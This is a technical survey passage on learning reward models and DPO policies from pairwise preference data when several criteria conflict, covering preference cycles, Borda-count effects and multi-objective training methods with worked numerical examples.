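| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 50% | 67% |

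A and C tie, so there is no cycle. Yet the score predicts that A beats C two-thirds of the time, and the average excess loss is 0.060 nats, slightly more than in the cycle. The absence of cycles therefore does not show that one score fits the data.

### Richer features expose more conflict

A reward model first turns each response into features and then computes a score from them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss into a part due to the features and a part due to the single score. Let $p$ be the true win rate for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be the average win rate over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from it. Write $D$ for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting one probability when another is true, and $\Delta r$ for the difference in scores. Then

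$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the features discard, while the agreement cost comes from win rates that the score cannot reproduce even though the features can distinguish them.

Suppose the features in the A, B, C cycle are too crude to distinguish A from C. A beats B 2/3 of the time and C beats B 1/3 of the time, so their average win rate against B is 1/2, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. If the features distinguish all three responses, they expose the cycle. The embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.057 nats, so the total is the same.

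Dong and colleagues prove that as the features become richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss cannot rise and a lower bound on the agreement cost cannot fall. They measured both terms on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of feature dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the richest representation can be worse than a coarser one.

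This conclusion does not hold for the best possible score. Their theory assumes that richer features preserve every distinction the poorer ones made. Any score available with the poorer features is then also available with the richer ones, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. A minimum at an intermediate dimension must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or features that violate the assumption. The theorem also limits the scores to a range that depends on the features, and for the DPO results Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed instead of retraining it. The finding that better features cannot remove the agreement cost is more secure.

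The theorem is about judgments pooled across annotators, where each annotator has one score per response and compares responses with logistic error, and $p$ is the average over annotators. None of the three tests separates criteria. The result also applies to several criteria if one randomly drawn criterion, with its own logistic error, decides each comparison. If a judge instead uses a fixed weighted sum of the criteria, with logistic error, fitting one score loses no agreement once the features are detailed enough.

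### What the score measures when it does not fit

Training produces a score for each response even when no set of scores fits all the judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this score ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate against the alternatives. The Borda voting rule ranks candidates the same way. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value.

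The result follows from the slope of the loss. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero. Leaving aside the small penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues include, this means that for each response $i$

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true win rate of $i$ over $j$. The model must therefore predict the right total number of wins for each response, though not the right win rate for each pair. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more true wins gets the higher score. In the last table, A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, B 45% and C 40%, which is why the score puts A above C despite their tie.

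A response can also come first by this count and still lose to a rival most of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairs, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would score red highest. Yet three of the five people prefer blue to both other colors. The same happens if one criterion decides 40% of comparisons and gives the first ranking, while another decides 60% and gives the second. Red leads because it always beats green. Without green in the data, blue would score higher than red, so the order of two responses can depend on what else the judge compared them with.

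Borda count also ignores how much better a response is. Suppose response X is better than Y by 0.1 on both accuracy and clarity, but worse by 10 on safety. If each criterion decides a third of the comparisons, X wins two-thirds of them and gets the higher score, although Y's average over the three criteria is about 3.3 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with least-squares regression on numerical ratings, which converges to the average.

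They also propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context such as an unrecorded criterion. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They trained such a model on Anthropic's pooled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without indicating which criterion applied to each record, and the model's uncertainty rose where the two criteria conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by creating this conflict. Ranking responses by a cautious estimate from the distribution made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken response. A wide distribution is a sign to developers that something unrecorded matters, but it does not identify the criteria or give a score for each.

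### The choice of pairs and the form of the score

Real datasets contain some pairs more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then recovers the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

These weights can decide the ranking. In the A, B, C cycle, suppose 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10% are between each of the other two pairs. The best single score then ranks A first, C second and B last, and predicts that A beats B 64% of the time. If 80% of the comparisons are between B and C instead, the order becomes B, A, C. The judge behaves identically in both cases, so the order changes only because the developer chose to compare some pairs more often than others.

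Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an exact fit. The Bradley-Terry model can represent the data if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ and the draw of one does not affect the draw of the other. A developer can arrange this by taking every preferred response from a "good" generator and every rejected one from a "bad" generator. The score that fits is

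$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the good generator is to produce the response. This removes the misfit, but it does not separate criteria. If the good generator is more accurate, clearer and safer, the score will combine all three.

The form of the reward head can also cause problems. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that Bradley-Terry training of a linear head on fixed features can rank one response below another even when every judge prefers the first. If we treat each criterion as a judge, the same result means that a response can be better on every criterion and still get the lower score.

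In a small example, each response has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. One criterion equals $f_1 + 4f_2$ and decides 70% of comparisons, and the other equals $-f_1$ and decides 30%. The training data contain three responses with features (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0), which the first criterion ranks in that order and the second in reverse. The best linear head has weights of about 0.58 on $f_1$ and 0 on $f_2$. A new response with features (−0.1, 0.05) beats the response at (0,0) by 0.1 on both criteria, but the head gives it −0.058 and the other response 0. The head was fitted to how often each response won, and those win rates don't reveal that the first criterion depends mainly on $f_2$. Ge and colleagues show that a head can misrank two responses even when the training data include comparisons between them and the better one wins them all.

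### Why single-score training often works

Despite these results, training on a single score has produced capable and popular language models. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute part of this success to how developers collect data. Labels are expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and the Borda count amounts to counting wins. When the labels agree with some strict ranking, the top response wins every comparison, the next wins all but one, and so on, so the score reproduces the ranking. A response that beats all the others, called a Condorcet winner, also gets the highest score, even if the rest form a cycle.

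The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may be a poor sample of the preferences behind them. If the judge who decides each comparison by one of three equally likely criteria labels each pair of A, B and C once, the labels form a cycle a third of the time. Otherwise they form a ranking and the score reproduces it, but a second round of labeling would probably give a different ranking or a cycle. The judge who weights the criteria equally and tosses a coin on every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a developer would need many such triples to tell the two judges apart.

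Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental" because it results from limited budgets. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose keeping only the majority's choice before training. The score then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the color example, this puts blue first. But if the labels differ because they reflect different criteria, keeping only the majority's choice discards information. In the two-criterion version of that example, the criterion that decides 60% of comparisons would determine every majority, and the other would have no influence.

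Cycles may also be fairly rare among small sets of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes a simulation that varied the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these mixtures produced a majority cycle. Larger sets contain more triples, and Xiao and colleagues cite a result from the same work that, with three labelers and random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real criteria often agree, which makes cycles less likely.

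*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most observed cycles are noise. Removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This is evidence that cycles harm standard methods, but it is weaker evidence about what causes them. A method that assumes a consistent order cannot use a cycle, whether it came from careless judging or from judging on three criteria, so removing it could help in either case.

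It is similarly unclear why AI judges make cyclic choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that among 20 language models, the more capable ones were less likely to have cyclic preferences on questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Some cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears. Excluding the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60, and on a second set of tasks the correlation after this exclusion was not statistically significant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model has several coherent orderings and different answers reflect different ones. Pooling the answers then produces cycles, much as pooling criteria does.

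### Models that can represent a cycle

A reward model can fit a cycle if it gives each response a vector instead of a number. If A, B and C are spaced equally around a circle, and the preference between two responses depends on the angle from one to the other, each response can beat the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes this approach and tests it on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each test set has 216 to 363 instances, built from ratings in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and so on around the cycle.

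*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a fourth response that beats the other three on all the selected criteria. The models learned to pick out this response before they learned the cycle among the other three. A two-dimensional version of the vector model never learned the cycle, while a model with separate parts for ordered and cyclic preferences reached higher accuracy. In both papers, the researchers chose which criterion decided each comparison, so the tests measure whether a model can represent cycles, not how often judges produce them.

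Fitting the cycle still does not recover the criteria, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged. The same is true of the components learned from several judges.

### Comparing on each criterion and setting a target

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, avoid the problem by asking people to compare options on each criterion separately. For each criterion, they keep a preference matrix that lists how often each option beats every other. They then look for the best random mixture of options.

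With only one criterion, there is always a mixture that wins at least half the time against every option, called a von Neumann winner. With several criteria, there may be no mixture that achieves this on all of them. A developer therefore specifies a target set $S$ of acceptable combinations of win rates. For a self-driving car, for example, the target might be a win rate of at least 40% on comfort and 40% on speed. Write $P(\pi,\pi')$ for the list of win rates, one per criterion, of a mixture $\pi$ against a mixture $\pi'$. The Blackwell winner is the mixture that comes closest to the target against its worst opponent:

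$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\pi'} \; \text{distance}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\, S\big)$$

For A, B and C, suppose the target is a win rate of at least 50% against each response on every criterion, and measure distance from the target by the largest shortfall. Always picking A gives a win rate of 0% against B on safety, a shortfall of 50 points, and always picking B or C does no better. An equal mixture of the three, with ties counting half, has win rates against A of 1/6 on accuracy, 1/2 on clarity and 5/6 on safety. Its win rates against B and C are the same three numbers in a different order, so the largest shortfall is 33 points. No other mixture does better, because any other mixture gives at least one response a share below a third. Nothing beats A on accuracy, C on clarity or B on safety, so the win rate against that response on its best criterion falls below 1/6.

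Bhatia and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of the preference matrices corresponds to some target set, but that some target sets have a winner that no choice of weights can identify. Someone still has to choose the target set, which involves the same kind of value judgment as choosing weights.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving. In the first phase, 50 people compared five driving policies overall and on five criteria (aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk). One policy won the overall comparisons and also won under each of nine sets of weights. They had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and each gave a different mixture of the five policies. In the second phase, 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. Of these people, 66% preferred one mixture to the overall winner (p = 0.03), but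 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture.

The successful mixture shows that comparisons on separate criteria can lead to an option people prefer to the winner of the overall comparisons. But the evidence is modest. Correcting for having tested two mixtures would raise the p-value to about 0.06, and the losing mixture shows that the result depends heavily on the target set. The method also assumes a fixed list of options that people can compare repeatedly. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of options and in proportion to the number of criteria. A language model writes new responses to every prompt, so a developer would have to replace the matrices with models that predict the win rates on each criterion.

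## Direct training on pairs where the criteria disagree

When judges compare two responses on each criterion separately, the pair can get several labels, and these may disagree. The ordinary DPO loss uses only one label per pair. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several changes to the loss that let one policy learn from conflicting pairs, while others have dropped these pairs from the data.

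### What DPO learns from a conflicting pair

Suppose the chosen response is 2 points better than the rejected one on accuracy and 1 point worse on safety. Write $p$ for the chance that the policy, read as a reward model, gives to the judge's choice. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -(1-p)\,\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

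Neither the 2 nor the −1 appears in it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same factor multiplies every token's contribution. If the chosen response contains a correct date and a dangerous instruction, the update pushes up the probability of both. It also pushes down the probability of every part of the rejected response, including any safety warning.

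A simple example shows the effect on later responses. Suppose a policy's implicit score is $u$ times accuracy plus $v$ times safety, with both weights at 0 before training. The policy initially gives the preferred response a 50% chance of winning, so a gradient step of size 1 adds half of the pair's score difference, (2, −1), which makes $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5$. If two later responses are equally accurate but one is safer by a point, the policy now gives the safer one a 38% chance of being preferred.

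One more comparison can undo this. If a judge picks the safer of those two responses, the next step raises $v$ by 0.62, to 0.12. So a conflicting pair does no lasting harm when the judge weighs the criteria consistently and other pairs show the value of safety. The policy then learns the judge's total score, as in ordinary training on one score.

### The same pair with opposite labels

Suppose the data contain both labels for this pair. Call the more accurate response $y_1$ and the safer one $y_2$. Let $q$ be the policy's predicted chance that $y_1$ is better, and let $m$ be the policy's implicit score gap between the two responses. The accuracy label contributes the gradient $(q-1)\nabla m$ and the safety label contributes $q\nabla m$. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that every criterion shares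 the direction $\nabla m$ and only the coefficient differs.

The simplest way to train on both labels is to add the two losses with weights $w$ and $1-w$, a method known as DPO loss weighting. The gradients then sum to

$$w(q-1)\nabla m + (1-w)\,q\,\nabla m = (q-w)\nabla m$$

This is zero when $q = w$. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, training moves the policy toward an 80% preference for $y_1$. With equal weights the target is 50%, where the policy started, so the pair has no effect. The result would be the same if $y_2$ were safer by 10 points instead of 1.

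With many labels per criterion, the size of each gap does affect the result, because it changes how often the judges err. If their errors follow the logistic curve, $y_1$ wins 88% of the accuracy comparisons and 27% of the safety comparisons, and equal loss weights give a target of 57.5%. A judge who added up the two scores with weights of 0.5 would prefer $y_1$ 62% of the time. Loss weighting therefore imitates a judge who decides by one criterion drawn at random, with the weights as the probabilities. Adding up the losses from separate labels thus recreates the pooled data, which a single score may be unable to fit.

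### How common conflicting pairs are

How often criteria disagree depends on the criteria and on how researchers count. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared helpfulness with one other criterion at a time and left out ties. In HelpSteer, where people scored responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria, helpfulness disagreed with correctness on 3% of pairs and with brevity on 77%. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores, helpfulness disagreed with each of honesty, instruction following and truthfulness on 16% to 19% of pairs.

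Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, found that quality and conciseness labels conflicted in 60% of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People had judged quality, while the shorter summary was automatically labeled more concise.

Vu and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if any two of its criteria disagreed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two criteria (helpfulness and harmlessness), 50–60% of the pairs their method selected were conflicting. The share was 29–44% on UltraFeedback, with four criteria, and 58–80% on HelpSteer, with five. If the criteria were independent coin tosses, 50% of pairs would conflict with two criteria, 87.5% with four and 94% with five, so the UltraFeedback criteria agree much more often than independent ones would.

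These are shares of selected pairs, so they are weak evidence about the datasets as a whole. The policies in training wrote the responses, reward models supplied the labels, and the selection method, OGC-DPO, favors conflicts. It chooses which pair to label and on which criterion. For each criterion, it trains a small model to predict the label, and it prioritizes labels predicted to contradict the policy's current preference. It also favors updates unlike those it has already collected for that criterion. For example, if one response has a predicted 80% chance of winning on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, the policy's single preference for the pair must differ from at least one of these predictions by 25 points or more. A pair on which the criteria agree loses its priority once the policy agrees too.

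### Subtracting the other criteria

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, is the starting point for much of this work. It trains on the labels for one criterion and takes the others into account through reward models. For accuracy with weight $w$ and safety with weight $1-w$, the loss on a pair with an accuracy label is

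$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[m - (1-w)\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $m$ is the policy's implicit score gap between the response that won on accuracy and the one that lost, and $r_s$ is a reward model for safety.

The formula follows from the policy's goal of learning the weighted total of the two scores. If $m$ is the gap in that total, subtracting the safety part and dividing by $w$ leaves the gap in accuracy, which the accuracy labels should match under the Bradley-Terry model.

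In the running example, the accuracy gap is 2 and the safety gap is −1. With equal weights, the loss is lowest on average when $(m + 0.5)/0.5 = 2$, so $m = 0.5$, which is the weighted total $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1$. If the more accurate response were 3 points worse on safety, the same calculation would give $m = -0.5$, and the policy would learn to prefer the less accurate response. So MODPO accounts for the size of the safety gap, which loss weighting does not do when each criterion has one label.

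The method needs comparisons on at least one criterion and a reward model for each of the others. Judges can supply the data for those reward models as comparisons or as ratings of single responses. A developer trains each reward model once but has to train a new policy for every choice of weights. Errors in a reward model carry over to the policy, because the loss uses the estimated gap as if it were exact. Since the formula divides by $w$, the training criterion cannot have a weight of zero.

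Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, and on answering questions from Wikipedia passages. They report that it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, with a third of the computation. This supports MODPO as a more efficient way to optimize the same weighted sum, but all the separate information about safety comes from the reward model.

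### Mixing the targets

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, train on several responses to a prompt at once. Each criterion $k$ has a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the responses, with more probability on the better ones. The method, λ-DPO, averages these distributions with weights $\lambda_k$ and trains the policy to match the average:

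$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\sum_i \Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i)\Big) \log P_\theta(y_i), \qquad P_\theta(y_i) \propto \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The loss is linear in the target, so it equals the weighted sum of the losses for the separate criteria, as the paper's appendix shows. With two responses and one definite winner per criterion, the method is again DPO loss weighting.

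Averaging the criteria's target distributions can rank responses differently from averaging their scores. For example, responses A, B and C might score (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2) on accuracy, clarity and safety, with each criterion's target proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average target gives A 42%, C 29.4% and B 28.2%, but the weighted sum of scores ranks B above C, at 1.9 to 1.8. C overtakes B in the mixture because the exponential amplifies top scores, and C's top score is on clarity, which has a higher weight than safety, where B is best.

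Sun, Wang and colleagues also say that a user can change the weights after training without changing the model. Their loss, as written, does not support this claim, because the policy $P_\theta$ does not take the weights $\lambda$ as an input. If training draws the weights at random, the loss averages over the draws, and the policy learns the target for the average weights.

For each criterion, the method needs a distribution over several responses or a set of ratings for them, which UltraFeedback provides. On six general benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 43.7% with DPO. But putting all the weight on one criterion already gave 45.5% to 45.8%, so at least 70% of the gain came without mixing criteria. The benchmarks also don't show how performance on each criterion changed, so these results are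 better evidence for training on ranked lists than for this way of resolving conflicts between criteria.

### Adjusting the gradients

Chen and colleagues keep a separate DPO loss for each criterion and change how the gradients are combined. Their method, which adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, starts from the weighted average of the gradients, $g_0$, and searches within a fixed distance of $g_0$ for the direction that most helps the criterion that improves least.

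For example, suppose the accuracy loss has gradient $(1, 0)$ and the safety loss has gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their weighted average $g_0$ is $(0.68, 0.16)$. A small step against $g_0$ lowers the accuracy loss at a rate of 0.68 but raises the safety loss at a rate of 0.28. If the search may move up to half the length of $g_0$, it adds a correction in the direction of the safety gradient, giving $(0.47, 0.44)$. A step against this vector lowers both losses, accuracy at a rate of 0.47 and safety at a rate of 0.07.

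In large models, Chen and colleagues found that the correction often gave too much influence to the criterion with the lower weight. They therefore cap each criterion's share of the correction at its own weight. If the search returns shares of 0.5 and 0.5, for instance, the cap changes them to 0.5 and 0.2, which turns the correction toward accuracy. (In the worked example the cap has no effect, because the safety gradient is the only one in the correction and the method rescales the correction to a fixed length.)

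No such adjustment works for a single pair with opposite labels, because its two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and any step that lowers one loss raises the other. The method can help only when a batch contains different pairs, some of which allow safety to improve without reducing accuracy.

The convergence theorem also restricts what the method can achieve. Chen and colleagues prove that any limit of the updates is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Ordinary loss weighting is also meant to reach such points. They also prove that the limit is Pareto critical, meaning no small step improves every criterion at once, but this is true of any critical point of a loss with positive weights. The adjustment can still matter in practice, since a neural network's loss has many critical points and training usually stops before reaching one.

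The method needs labels for each criterion but no reward models. On the Reddit summaries, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved a Llama model's ability to pick out the better summary, but only the adjusted gradients also improved its ability to pick out the shorter one. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 was told to put harmlessness first and compared responses from models trained with the method to responses from the baselines. The method won 79% of comparisons in one setting and 43% in another. It appears to find better compromises on average, though not at every choice of weights.

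### Setting floors instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how safe a policy must be than to say how much safety is worth. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, maximize one criterion and set a minimum for each of the others. Let $P_1(\pi)$ be the policy's win rate on the main criterion against responses from a fixed comparison policy, and $P_2(\pi)$ its win rate on another. Their method, MOPO, solves

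$$\max_\pi \; P_1(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_2(\pi) \ge b$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Suppose the comparison policy outputs A, B or C with equal probability and ties count half. A then wins 83% of the time on accuracy and 17% on safety, while B wins 50% on accuracy and 83% on safety. If the policy must win at least 40% of the time on safety and we ignore the drift penalty, the best policy gives A 65% of the time and B 35%. It wins exactly 40% on safety and 72% on accuracy. Maximizing a weighted sum of win rates would instead give A every time if safety had less than half the weight of accuracy, and B every time if it had more, so a search over weights would miss this mixture.

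With the drift penalty, the solution does take the form of a weighted sum:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{P_1(y) + \lambda P_2(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $P_1(y)$ and $P_2(y)$ are the win rates of a single response. The algorithm finds $\lambda$ by raising it while the policy is below the floor and lowering it when the policy is above the floor. MOPO users therefore choose a floor instead of a weight, as they would with Bhatia and colleagues' target sets.

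The floor applies to an average over responses and prompts. In the example, the policy meets the floor even though it gives the least safe response 65% of the time. A policy could also meet it by being very safe on prompts about poetry while being unsafe on prompts about explosives. Because a developer rarely knows in advance which floors are achievable, the practical version resets them during training to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. It also uses a deliberately low estimate of each win rate to allow for errors in a finite dataset.

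Agnihotri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, humor and harmlessness, and scored it with separate reward models. Reinforcement learning on a single criterion scored highest on that criterion, with 0.76 for helpfulness and 0.53 for humor, but fell below zero on the other two. Among the methods that trained on all three criteria, MOPO had the best normalized scores for helpfulness (0.39) and humor (0.22). PARM, which takes the user's weights as an input, did better on harmlessness (0.23 against MOPO's 0.17). MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08 on the same three criteria, much lower than expected from Zhou and colleagues' results. Agnihotri and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so the gap may partly reflect how well they tuned each one.

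### Telling the model which criteria a response won

The methods so far all reduce the labels for a pair to one preference. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the model the labels as part of its input. It tests this on image generators, not language models, but the loss has the same form.

For each pair, a list $\gamma$ records whether one response wins, loses or ties on each criterion. In the running example, $\gamma$ for $y_1$ is (win on accuracy, lose on safety), and $-\gamma$ swaps the wins and losses. Write $m(\gamma)$ for the policy's implicit score gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ when the input includes $\gamma$. The loss is

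$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m(\gamma)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-m(-\gamma)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to favor $y_1$ when the input specifies more accuracy and less safety. The second trains it to favor $y_2$ when the input specifies the reverse. The two labels no longer cancel, because they apply to different inputs. After training, a user requests a response that wins on every criterion.

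In a conflicting pair, neither option wins on every criterion, so the model has to combine what it learned about accuracy from one part of the input with what it learned about safety from another. Jang and colleagues tested this by training on conflicting pairs alone. Their five criteria were the original human choice and scores from four automatic models, which covered aesthetics, the match between image and prompt, and overall quality. The table gives the percentage of images that beat those of the untrained generator, averaged over six automatic metrics. Every run used the same amount of data.

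| Training method | Random sample of pairs | Agreeing pairs only | Conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 66.7 | 78.7 | 59.0 |
| DPO with $\gamma$ as input | 81.1 | not reported | 77.0 |

With $\gamma$ as an input, training on conflicting pairs alone produced better results than ordinary DPO on a random sample. This is good evidence that conflicting pairs contain usable information and that the ordinary loss wastes it. However, four of the six metrics came from the models that had labeled the training data, so the results partly measure how well the generator learned to produce outputs that those models score highly.

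Requesting a single criterion gave partial control. When Jang and colleagues asked for a win on aesthetics alone, the aesthetic win rate rose from 92% to 96%, but the win rate for matching the prompt fell from 58% to 49%. For both overall-quality scores, asking for a win on that score alone gave a lower result on it than asking for a win on everything. The criteria also conflicted during training. Without randomly hiding some of the labels, the model did very well on aesthetics but lost its gains on matching the prompt.

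Jang and colleagues argue that the trained model recovers the weighted scores for the separate criteria, up to a constant. This does not follow, because $\gamma$ already specifies which response is favored. Whenever the input is (win on accuracy, lose on safety), the favored response is the one that wins on accuracy and loses on safety. The Bradley-Terry model learns the size of a gap from how often the weaker response wins. Here the weaker response never wins, so the loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows. The model can therefore learn which direction counts as better on each criterion, but it cannot learn from the labels how much better a response is.

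### Discarding conflicting pairs

The table also shows why developers discard conflicting pairs. Ordinary DPO scored 12 points higher when trained on agreeing pairs than on a random sample. Filtering reduced the dataset by 82%, but every update then favored a response that was better on all five criteria. Agnihotri and colleagues' test on three criteria also gives filtering some support, since DPO trained on agreeing pairs scored higher than MODPO on each criterion.

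Vu and colleagues, by contrast, found that excluding conflicting pairs from OGC-DPO training lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Each run used 1,800 labels. The drop was largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

The two results are compatible because the experiments used conflicting pairs differently. In Jang and colleagues' baseline, each conflicting pair had one overall label, which DPO applied to every criterion. OGC-DPO requests a label for a named criterion and combines the gradients with the method of Chen and colleagues. It can request a safety label without a helpfulness label, so a conflicting pair need not bring opposite labels into training. The OGC-DPO experiment therefore shows that conflicting pairs are worth labeling on well-chosen criteria, but not that training on both labels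 of the same pair helps. The same reward models also supplied the labels and the scores, so the result may not carry over to human judgments.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that DPO on pairs where the criteria agree missed many of the Pareto optimal policies in a synthetic problem where those policies were known. This is expected, because such pairs contain no information about trade-offs. If the preferred response is better on both accuracy and safety, it wins under any positive weights.

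Discarding conflicting pairs also removes the data needed to train separate reward signals. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which the criteria agree, the accuracy labels are identical to the safety labels, and two reward heads trained on them would learn the same thing. Only conflicting pairs, and pairs with a tie on one criterion, can teach the heads to differ. Filtering can still be a sensible way to train one generally better policy.

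### When the conflict matters

Two criteria can disagree on some pairs and still improve together, because conflict depends on which responses are paired. A, B and C conflict with each other, but a response that scored (3,3,3) would be at least as good as each of them on every criterion. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore tested whether the rate of conflict in the data predicts whether MODPO can improve two criteria at once. They trained models at five or six weights for each combination and scored the models' responses with a reward model that rates several criteria. The table shows where training improved both helpfulness and the other criterion.

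| Criterion paired with helpfulness | Conflicting pairs | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 3% | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 7% | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| More verbose (HelpSteer) | 23% | only 0.9 |
| Less verbose (HelpSteer) | 77% | none |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 16% | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18% | none |
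| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19% | none |

On HelpSteer, there were fewer joint improvements when the criteria conflicted more. The two rows for verbosity come from the same pairs with the labels reversed, so their rates add up to 100%. Whether verbosity conflicts with helpfulness therefore depends on whether the developer counts more or less verbosity as better.

The rates on UltraFeedback were moderate, but the second criterion got worse at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of this to long, repetitive responses. Some UltraFeedback models wrote about 970 words per response, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition during generation, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on UltraFeedback and hardly changed on HelpSteer. Part of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness therefore came from a reward model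 that gave long, repetitive answers lower scores on both.

They describe the difference as one between human and AI labels, but they also used different base models for the two datasets and trained each model only once, so the cause is uncertain. It is safest to read rates below about 10% as a sign that one policy can serve both criteria, very high rates as a sign of a real trade-off, and rates near 20% as inconclusive. The rate also counts a disagreement of 0.1 points the same as one of 10, so rare conflicts can still be important if they involve serious harm.

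### Which losses add information

All these methods need labels for each criterion, which changing the loss cannot supply. The labels can come from people, reward models or a rule such as "shorter wins". With only overall comparisons, MODPO has no data for its safety model, MOPO has no win rate to constrain, and $\gamma$ has a single entry.

Loss weighting and λ-DPO average the preferences from each criterion, while adjusted gradients change how training approaches a compromise. MOPO lets the developer specify the compromise as a minimum that a criterion must meet. These methods change how much influence the existing labels have, and the trained policy does not provide a score for each criterion.

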